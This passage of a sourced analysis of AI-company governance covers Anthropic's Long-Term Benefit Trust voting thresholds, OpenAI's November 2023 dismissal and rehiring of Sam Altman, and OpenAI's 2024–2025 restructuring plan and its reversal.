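From November 2025, the first route requires 75 percent of the founders' stock, at least 50 percent of Series A and 75 percent of the other preferred votes. The second route requires 85 percent of all votes.

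These numbers don't match Anthropic's description well. The thresholds rise only once, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, whereas Anthropic had written of increases "as the Trust's power phases in". Until then, the first route needed only a simple majority in each of three groups. Stein-Perlman thought the description was "odd and misleading" if it referred to these rules. One possible justification for the extra year is that it let stockholders see how a board with a Trust majority behaved before the override became harder to use.

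The charter also requires at least 75 percent of the directors to approve such an amendment, which means four on a board of five. This safeguard does get stronger as the Trust elects more directors. When the Trust elected one director, the other four could pass the amendment without him. With two Trust directors, at least one of them must agree, and with three, at least two. The trustees can replace a director who seems ready to vote their powers away.

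### A worked count of the votes

Stein-Perlman tried to find out how many voting shares each stockholder held and concluded that public information was not enough, so the figures here are invented. They assume that Anthropic's stockholders, apart from the Trust, have 1,000 votes, of which the founders hold 400. The table shows the smallest number of votes each group would have to supply under the group-by-group route.

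| Holders | Votes held | Needed until November 2025 | Needed from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 400 | 201 | 300 |
| Series A investors | 100 | 51 | 50 |
| Later investors with votes | 400 | 201 | 300 |
| Employees and other common stockholders | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 453 | 650 |

Under the earlier rule, holders of 453 votes, less than half of the total, could have met the threshold. The later rule requires almost 200 more votes, although the number required from Series A falls by one, from a majority to exactly half.

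If the seven co-founders held equal stakes, any four could at first have formed the founders' majority. From November 2025, six would have to agree, so two dissenters could block this route.

The other route pools everyone's votes and requires 750 at first and 850 later. The founders and the later investors have 800 votes between them, so they could have met the earlier threshold without any Series A votes, but they would need 50 more from the Series A investors or the employees to meet the later one. All the investors and employees together have only 600 votes, so they can't override the Trust by either route unless some founders join them.

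The founders can be sure of blocking the other holders only while they keep more than 15 percent of the votes. If they had only 100 of the 1,000 votes, the other holders' 900 would exceed the 85 percent threshold. Anthropic later rearranged its share classes for its public stock offering, and the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

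### The argument that the Trust may be powerless

Stein-Perlman had asked for these thresholds in an earlier AI Lab Watch essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that everything Anthropic had made public was consistent with the trustees losing their powers as soon as they did something stockholders disliked, though he did not claim to know that the Trust was weak.

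His first concern was the failsafe, which outsiders could not judge without knowing its thresholds. He feared that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach a supermajority by themselves. He also worried about the stockholders' right to "enforce" the Trust, which he did not understand but which sounded to him like a way around the trustees. Stockholders might never have to use either power, because trustees who knew about it might avoid any conflict. He treated the secrecy itself as evidence, because he thought Anthropic had very little to lose by publishing at least the percentages unless they made the company look bad.

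He accepted that someone might need power over the Trust, in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate, and objected mainly to the secrecy.

The fear about Amazon and Google is the easiest to answer. Israel said in 2024 that neither company owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count towards a supermajority. He said the same of the Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before its collapse. The charter partly supports this, because its thresholds leave out non-voting preferred stock. The Fly's *Google owns 14% stake in Anthropic, holds no voting rights* relays a New York Times report on documents that Anthropic filed in an antitrust case against Google. According to the documents, Google had no votes, no board seat and no board observer. This is better evidence than an interview, because a false statement to a court would have been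 risky. Investors without votes may still have influence, because Anthropic needs their capital.

The right to enforce the Trust also looks less threatening than Stein-Perlman first thought. He later reported in a LessWrong comment that an independent person had told him the right was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He had not verified this, but it fits Delaware's rules for purpose trusts, and the right to enforce the rules doesn't let anyone dictate the trustees' decisions. It could still cause trouble, because the rules tell trustees to balance profit with the mission. A stockholder could sue them for ignoring profit, but members of the public have no right to sue if the mission is neglected.

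The charter's voting thresholds give the Trust mixed protection. Until November 2025, Stein-Perlman thought they were "pretty low", but after looking into the share classes he tentatively called them "super reasonable". The separate vote for Series A is a particular strength. That round's investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, and holders like him have reasons besides profit to keep the Trust. But they could sell their shares, and the 85 percent route may not require their votes.

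The numbers also weaken his inference from Anthropic's secrecy, since the company had kept quiet about terms he later found acceptable.

His point about deterrence still holds, since the worked count suggests that outside investors would have great difficulty removing the Trust against the founders' wishes. The Trust is much weaker when founders and investors want the same thing. Anthropic wrote that it did not want its leaders to put being first to market above all other objectives. If they ever did, many investors would probably agree with them, and the two groups together could override the trustees. The trustees would then depend on some founders or Series A investors dissenting.

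One reader replied to Stein-Perlman's essay that few governance structures of any kind are very effective, especially in extreme cases, so outsiders should expect little from the Trust until they have considerable evidence in its favour. Another reader distinguished structures that fail by design from those that look sound but fail in practice. The charter is evidence only about the design, and at the end of 2023 there was no conduct to assess. The Trust's first selection of a director was originally planned for that autumn, but Anthropic did not announce it until May 2024.

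The charter is incomplete even as evidence about the design. It appears to forbid changes that harm the Trust while the Class T stock exists, although Stein-Perlman distrusted his own reading of that clause. The pseudonymous writer loops studied a later version of the charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) and found no provision letting other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required its consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. But Anthropic and its lawyers both say that stockholders can act without the trustees, so loops concluded that the override mechanism must be in the trust agreement, the contract that governs the Trust. That agreement was still unpublished on 7 October 2026.

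Morley and colleagues write that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts use "a single, harmonized set of processes" for changes that could materially alter the Trust, so the percentages in the agreement are probably the same as those in the charter. The 75 percent board vote is less certain to apply to the agreement. If it doesn't, a large enough majority of stockholders might be able to rewrite the rules for appointing trustees without changing the charter. Different people would then cast the Class T stock's votes, even though the stock would keep all of them.

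A commenter also noticed that the charter seems to allow the Class T stock to come under a voting agreement, a contract in which stockholders promise to vote a certain way, and asked whether anyone could use one to direct the Trust's votes. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to promise to announce any major change to the Trust promptly. He also asked it to publish the trust agreement or, failing that, to let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and say publicly whether it raised serious concerns.

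## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and reverses itself

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The dismissal is the clearest case so far of a custodian body using its full power against its own company's chief executive. Much of what happened has since come out in interviews, a law firm's review and sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit, though the witnesses disagree on parts of it.

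### A board of six

In about a year the board had shrunk from nine members to six, because the directors could not agree on whom to add, as Altman recalled in March 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, had all left. Altman, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were outsiders without equity:

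- Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Because the nonprofit controlled the business, the board could also dismiss the chief executive without anyone's permission, as Confino (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. It did not need approval even from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion over five years.

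Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In October 2025 he testified that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). So the board could use its most important power only after several directors had happened to leave for different reasons.

The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. Most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not check her second-hand stories with the people involved. He knew of no director who had interviewed the witnesses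 he suggested, and when a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it had not occurred to him.

### From Friday to Tuesday

The board told Altman of his dismissal a few minutes before it told the public. It stated that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). The directors made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed.

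Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning. He testified in May 2026 that he could not get clear reasons from the directors, and he called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In public, Microsoft was calm at first, promising on the Friday to stay committed to Murati and her team (O'Brien 2023). Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had at first accepted the decision, because "the board gets to do this", and had begun to plan a new research effort. That evening, OpenAI's executives told him they would fight.

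By Altman's account, two directors called him on Saturday morning to ask if he would discuss returning. The executives also met the board and warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Around the same time, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and did not know which side had proposed it. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but worried about practical obstacles, but according to press reports at the time, Dario Amodei refused to negotiate.

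The talks with Altman failed on Sunday night, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati, who had spent her two days in the job trying to bring Altman back. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Shear then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing.

Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever was among them and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

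On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, but without their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

### Whether safety was the reason

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not a full report. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and concluded that the directors had not acted out of worry about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

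Toner and McCauley describe the reasons for the dismissal differently. In a 2024 podcast, Toner accused Altman of repeatedly giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it impossible to know how well they worked. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. In a deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She had growing doubts about the board's oversight at a time when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

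Altman and others at OpenAI have responded to several of these charges. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name for speed and that he had no personal financial interest in it. At the trial, Altman disagreed with the four former colleagues, including Sutskever and Murati, who had testified that he misled them. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

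The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is particularly weak. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo also covered the episode, but he admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had thought he knew because of information from Murati.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale's finding means that the directors did not dismiss Altman because they thought a particular product was dangerous. Toner and McCauley mostly claim that they could not believe what he told them and so could not judge whether any product was dangerous. A nonprofit board that meets occasionally and relies on the chief executive for information cannot protect the public from an unsafe model if that information is false. In that sense a loss of trust is a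 safety concern, even if no accident or dangerous model prompted it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, assumed that the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo was true. He testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

WilmerHale's review also deserves some caution. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and after the review they recommended that the board endorse his rehiring. But Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, and the summary includes findings that favour the old board. For example, WilmerHale accepted that the statement of 17 November accurately gave the directors' reasons, though this finding concerns what they believed and leaves open whether Altman had deceived them.

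### Why the decision did not hold

At the trial, Musk's lawyers confronted Altman with his podcast remarks that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he had called "its own kind of governance failure". California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reported that Altman's lawyer then had him clarify that the outgoing board had itself fired him, rehired him and appointed the new directors. Both points are correct. No court, investor or stockholder vote overruled the board, and it could lawfully have refused every demand. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) distinguishes between having the legal right to intervene and actually intervening. OpenAI's directors intervened but couldn't keep the company together afterwards.

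The staff could leave and had jobs available elsewhere. Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk in 2017 that a resignation would change little once AGI was close. That may be true of one resignation, but if hundreds of employees had resigned at once, the board would have controlled very little.

Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale at risk, but it went ahead after Altman returned. The outside directors had no equity, but the employees did, and the employees decided the outcome. The letter doesn't show how many signed for money, out of loyalty to Altman, or in anger at a decision nobody had explained. Toner later claimed that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

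Microsoft supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models, so the directors could hardly sustain a long conflict with it. Microsoft also depended much less on OpenAI's survival than OpenAI did on Microsoft. Nadella had said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He explained in court that he meant the technology, and that Microsoft would have kept its position in it even if OpenAI had imploded: "It all just doesn't disappear." But he could have lost the people, and he testified that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from going to Google or Musk, or founding a rival.

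Microsoft's job offer also weakened Toner's reply to the executives. She was right about the law, since the directors' duty was to the mission, and closing OpenAI might serve that mission if it stopped dangerous work. But in November 2023 its researchers would probably have continued that work at Microsoft, whose board answers to ordinary stockholders. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would fit its mission, but that the answer at that point was "definitely" no. He had raised his concerns about Altman because he feared that OpenAI could be "destroyed", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. The same fear may explain why he changed sides.

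The directors could have tried to persuade the staff and Microsoft, but they gave no reasons beyond the one sentence about candour. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, or to avoid being sued. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that a company lawyer also put pressure on Toner, which she described as an intimidation tactic. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they could not examine. Even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, was asking them for evidence.

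### Who chose the next board

OpenAI's directors elect their own successors, so the old board formally chose the new one. But Altman strongly influenced the choice, because he made new directors a condition of his return. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had suggested Taylor before that weekend and that Summers was one of the old board's suggestions. At the trial, jurors also saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible directors. The chief executive and the largest investor therefore both influenced who sat on the board that was supposed to restrain them.

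In March 2024 Altman regained his board seat, and the board set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. It also elected Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. These three had far more experience of running large organisations than Toner or McCauley. But Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

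### Whether the directors or the structure failed

There is a good case that the structure was sound but the directors used it badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, a serious misjudgment for someone who worked with them every day. The directors also appointed an interim chief executive who had supplied much of their evidence but soon worked to undo their decision.

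A more careful board might have done better by hiring outside investigators, writing down its findings, warning Microsoft shortly before the announcement and finding a successor who had seen the evidence and found it convincing. Nothing in OpenAI's structure prevented this. The structure also let the directors remove the chief executive without asking the investors, as its founders had intended.

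But the structure contributed to some of the directors' mistakes. An open inquiry would have alerted Altman, who managed the staff, controlled most of the information and had a vote on the board. Sutskever kept the memo from him for that reason. The directors therefore had to choose between acting secretly, which lost them support, and investigating openly, which might have lost them their majority, since one changed vote would have ended it. By Toner's account, Altman had already tried to push her off the board that autumn over an article in which she praised Anthropic. Sutskever admitted that he had at one point supported her removal.

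Better conduct by the directors would not have removed the staff's equity or OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computers. Witnesses have since made many of the directors' reasons public under oath, and Altman still runs OpenAI. This is only weak evidence that explaining those reasons in 2023 would not have been enough, because employees might have reacted differently before the new board had cleared him. The directors' conduct seems the most likely reason the decision collapsed within days, but even a well-prepared board could probably have dismissed Altman only if much of the staff had accepted it. Toner and McCauley drew a broader lesson, quoted in TIME, that self-regulation without external oversight becomes unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

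### Anthropic's assurance to its investors

That same weekend, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. TIME's explanation is that Anthropic's board, unlike OpenAI's, was accountable to stockholders.

That difference matters after a dismissal. The directors of any ordinary company can also dismiss a chief executive overnight, but stockholders who disagree can then elect other directors. In November 2023, Anthropic's stockholders had chosen its entire board. Israel was able to reassure investors partly because the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not yet elected any directors.

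His assurance became much harder to defend a year later, once the Trust could elect a majority of the directors. A majority is enough to replace a chief executive, and investors cannot vote those directors out. Amodei's more modest claim, that such a crisis is much less likely at Anthropic, is easier to defend. If Anthropic's directors acted as hastily as OpenAI's did, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, which is a real strength of the Trust. Nobody above OpenAI's board could correct it, so the pressure to reverse course came from employees who threatened to leave.

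Investors could also take comfort from the failsafe, through which a large enough majority of stockholders could lawfully achieve by a vote what OpenAI's staff and Microsoft achieved by threats. That is less welcome to anyone who relies on the Trust to restrain Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic also needs its investors' money and its researchers' work, as OpenAI did. And if directors chosen by the Trust ever dismissed Amodei, he and the other founders could use their own shares to help vote away the trustees' powers, whereas Altman had no such votes in 2023.

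## 2024 to May 2025: OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control, and its reversal

In the year after Altman's return, OpenAI's investors began to make their money conditional on a new structure. According to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025), Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI would move control of its core business from the nonprofit to a public benefit corporation. OpenAI published such a plan in December. On 5 May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

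### Money that depended on a new structure

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Engadget reported that the money would become debt if OpenAI did not turn itself into a for-profit business within two years. Debt, unlike stock, has to be repaid. OpenAI lost about $5 billion that year, so it could probably have repaid the debt only with money from other investors, who might well have wanted it to become a for-profit too. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, secured similar protection in early 2025. It could claw back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring did not go ahead, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

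Not for Private Gain (2025) asked whether the nonprofit's board had approved a funding round with such a condition. If it had, the directors responsible for the old structure had agreed to a penalty for keeping it.

OpenAI (2024) made its public case for restructuring on 27 December. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but large companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI. It wanted to replace its investors' capped claims on profit with ordinary shares, which are easier to value and compare with a rival's shares. It also objected that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". That objection had little to do with the type of share, and OpenAI had deliberately put the mission ahead of investors in 2019.

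### What the December plan would have taken from the nonprofit

Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI promised this would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

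The nonprofit's influence would then have depended on the size of its stake. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a January 2025 report that put the stake at about $30 billion. That was between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation. Even with 19 percent, the nonprofit by default could not have elected a single director if the other stockholders voted together, so it would have become an ordinary minority investor.

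The nonprofit also stood to lose other rights. The plan did not mention the caps on investors' returns or the rule that kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence. Both were likely to change, according to Fortune (2024), which cited OpenAI's statement that it now saw its mission as "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". A right that takes effect when AGI arrives is hard to use if no single system marks that arrival.

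Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and asked how the company would distribute voting rights. He also worried that a rich nonprofit would give the corporation too much leeway to become a "normal company", as The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported. He thought the mission had to govern product decisions such as pricing and safety measures, and that even generous grants to hospitals and schools would not affect those decisions.

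### The price of control, and Musk's bid

A charity may sell what it owns, but it must receive fair value and use the proceeds for its purpose. OpenAI's founding certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable aims. On 6 December 2024, Christopher Lamerdin, a California deputy attorney general, cited this commitment in a letter to OpenAI. He asked how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth, The Markup reported.

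The nonprofit had control as well as a claim on profits, including everything above the caps. Buyers usually pay more per share for a controlling stake because it lets them choose the management and strategy. The extra amount is called a control premium. In December OpenAI offered shares in exchange for the nonprofit's financial interest but did not mention any payment for control.

California had dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross of California moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen wanted the same approach for OpenAI, with the money going to a nonprofit entirely separate from the company. In October 2024 he estimated that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion. According to Obsolete, the blogger Zvi later put it at 20 to 40 percent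 of the company, or $31 billion to $63 billion at the October valuation. These estimates are rough, since nobody had sold control of a comparable company. But even the lowest was at least as large as the whole stake the nonprofit was reportedly going to get, which would have left nothing to pay for its claim on profits.

In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the reported $30 billion value of the shares it would have received under the December plan. The bid could cause OpenAI trouble even if it had no chance of success. If the board had gone ahead with the plan on those terms, it would have had to explain to the attorneys general why the charity was better off with the shares.

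Musk's bid was a poor measure of the price, though. He owned a competitor, xAI, and could gain from making the restructuring slower or more expensive. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) called the bid a "gambit" and cited a report that Musk would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. The offer also covered everything the nonprofit had, so the difference between $97.4 billion and $30 billion was not the value of control alone. And a charity does not have to accept the highest offer if the sale would defeat its purpose. OpenAI's founders had refused in 2017 to give Musk control of AGI, and that objection did not depend on the price.

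The bid may also have made nonprofit control more attractive to OpenAI's management. Within days, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, a common defence against hostile takeovers. Not for Private Gain (2025) drew attention to this report in a follow-up letter in May.

### The campaign against the plan

The critics disagreed about whether any price would be enough. Not for Private Gain, a letter of 17 April 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, argued that no price would be. NBC DFW reported that the letter was also delivered to OpenAI's board later. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and several professors of corporate law.

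They started from the wording of the nonprofit's purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, but it is not the purpose itself. Brockman had made the same distinction in 2019, when he said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In the letter, they relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision under which the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals. They argued that a transaction that clearly threatens the purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal interest in the transaction have approved it.

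The signatories also argued that no sum of money could buy back the same influence over AGI. They compared the plan to a nonprofit for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

OpenAI had defended the plan mainly as a way to compete for investment and staff. The letter argued that a more competitive OpenAI would help humanity only if it was better for OpenAI to build AGI before its competitors did. It said OpenAI differed from those competitors mainly in its duty to put the public first, which the plan would remove. The letter also accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests to meet a release date and of breaking a promise to give 20 percent of its computing resources to a safety team.

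One objection was that if OpenAI could not raise money, the nonprofit might end up in full control of a company that no longer had much influence over AGI. The signatories answered that the OpenAI Charter already allowed for this, since it commits OpenAI to help a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI instead of racing it. That is a lot to ask of a company with thousands of employees. Their stronger argument was that OpenAI had never explained why simpler shares required an end to nonprofit control. A separate class of voting stock for the nonprofit would have allowed both.

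The letter also said that the attorneys general could oversee OpenAI's business only as long as a charity ran it. After that, enforcement would pass to the stockholders, most of whom would want more profit.

Twelve former employees made a related argument in a brief that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed in Musk's lawsuit on 11 April (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, 2025). They argued that giving up the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). They could also testify that nonprofit control had helped OpenAI recruit and keep people like them. The judge declined to accept the brief because it made factual claims that did not help her decide the legal questions then before her.

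A coalition of about 60 California nonprofits and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, focused more on the money. It first wrote to California's attorney general in January. On 9 April it filed a formal petition, which obliged him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that everything a California charity owns is subject to a charitable trust. It argued that OpenAI's 2019 transfer of staff and technology to a for-profit was acceptable only because the nonprofit's board remained in clear control, citing Aprill and colleagues, who had described the arrangement as "painstakingly structured" to protect the nonprofit's status as a charity. In the coalition's view, the control that made the arrangement lawful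 had already failed in November 2023, when people with a financial interest overturned the board's decision. The petition asked the attorney general to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits.

Fred Blackwell, who ran the San Francisco Foundation, wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to stay with the public. He told Politico that the campaign was not "about trying to stop the conversion" (quoted in the foundation's *News Round-Up*). In the foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, he valued the assets at more than $300 billion. That figure must be too high, because OpenAI as a whole was worth about that much, and Microsoft and other investors had large claims on it.

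The choice between the coalition's remedy and Not for Private Gain's depends largely on whether the directors could still overrule the company's management. If they could, their control was probably worth more to the mission than any endowment. If the events of November 2023 showed that they couldn't, it made sense to take the money and give it to people independent of OpenAI. Not for Private Gain partly accepted the coalition's diagnosis. It also asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to ensure that the board had its own staff and budget.

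### The decision of 5 May 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation, with the same mission as the nonprofit. Investors and employees would hold ordinary shares without caps. The nonprofit would become a "big shareholder", with a stake that independent advisers would support.

| | Structure before the change | December 2024 plan | Announcement of 5 May 2025 |
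|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit, as manager | New corporation | Nonprofit, by unspecified means |
| Managers' duty | Mission before profit | Balance mission, affected people and stockholders | The same balance, unless the charter says otherwise |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Not mentioned | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Small stake and all profit above the caps | Shares, amount not stated | Shares, amount not stated |
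| AGI technology | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Bret Taylor, the chair, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. SoftBank's finance chief told investors that, from SoftBank's point of view, "nothing has really changed" since the earlier plan, Obsolete reported. Taylor meant who controlled the board, while SoftBank meant what its shares would pay. SoftBank also reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion, Altman said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). If OpenAI's largest new investor would accept nonprofit control, the company had probably not needed to end it to raise money.

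The announcement did not define "control". Jill Horwitz, a scholar whose work the coalition had relied on, asked, in comments to Engadget, whether the nonprofit would appoint the corporation's directors forever and whether investors would have a say. OpenAI did not say whether the nonprofit could dismiss those directors, whether most of them would be independent, or whether the corporation would adopt the OpenAI Charter. Microsoft had not yet agreed to the plan.

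### OpenAI's reply to the coalition

OpenAI's lawyers answered some of these questions on 15 May, in a letter to California's attorney general about the coalition's petition. They wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. A sale of the company or a change to its mission would also need the nonprofit's consent.

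The lawyers then answered the earlier complaints by arguing that the new plan involved no conversion or change of control, so the nonprofit did not need to be paid for control and Musk's bid was irrelevant. They added that the health conversions of the 1990s were a bad precedent in any case, because California had acted under a statute that covers only health facilities. As Obsolete pointed out, they also criticised the coalition for claiming that OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control, although OpenAI was proposing this when the coalition made the claim.

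On the charitable trust, they argued that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its financial interests in the for-profit. They said it had received these in 2019 in exchange for what it transferred, at a value determined by an independent appraiser, and that nobody had diverted them since. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI gave charitable property away in 2019. But it assumes that control is not an asset, which was the main point in dispute.

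The lawyers compared OpenAI to Mozilla, the nonprofit whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, to show that a charity may pursue its purpose through a business. The comparison supports that general point about tax law, but it does not help answer the harder question of how much profit private investors may take, because Mozilla's subsidiary, as the letter describes it, earns money from commercial partners such as Google and Yahoo, whereas OpenAI's subsidiary had sold investors a large share of its future profits.

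They also wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of OpenAI's structure. According to Obsolete, this contradicted an earlier report that investors had offered more money than the October round could accept. Both may be true, since some investors can refuse while others offer more than enough. In that case, though, the refusals had not yet hurt OpenAI's fundraising much.

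Much of the letter was about Musk, whose name appears nearly twenty times. The lawyers suggested that the coalition's positions echoed those of competitors who would profit from OpenAI's downfall. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, objected to the implication that it was working with Musk. Not for Private Gain, a separate group, said it had no funding from OpenAI's competitors and that none of its signatories worked for one.

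Not for Private Gain had already responded to the revised plan in a follow-up letter, which welcomed the change but argued that votes were a poor substitute for direct management. As a stockholder, the nonprofit could elect directors and perhaps dismiss them, but could no longer make business decisions. If it dismissed directors for favouring profit, their replacements would have the same duty to balance profit against the mission and might reach the same decision.

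This argument probably overstates how much the law would constrain the directors. Directors of a public benefit corporation have wide discretion, so those the nonprofit chose could usually put safety first, but they would be almost as free to do the opposite. Not for Private Gain therefore asked for a clause in the corporation's charter making the mission the directors' primary duty. The final terms of October 2025 included a narrower version, limited to safety and security.

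### Why OpenAI changed course

OpenAI credited the reversal to "civic leaders" and its talks with the two attorneys general. It had reasons to be polite to both, because it still needed the attorneys general not to object and wanted better relations with California's nonprofits. In April it had appointed a commission, including the labour leader Dolores Huerta, to advise on its charitable work.

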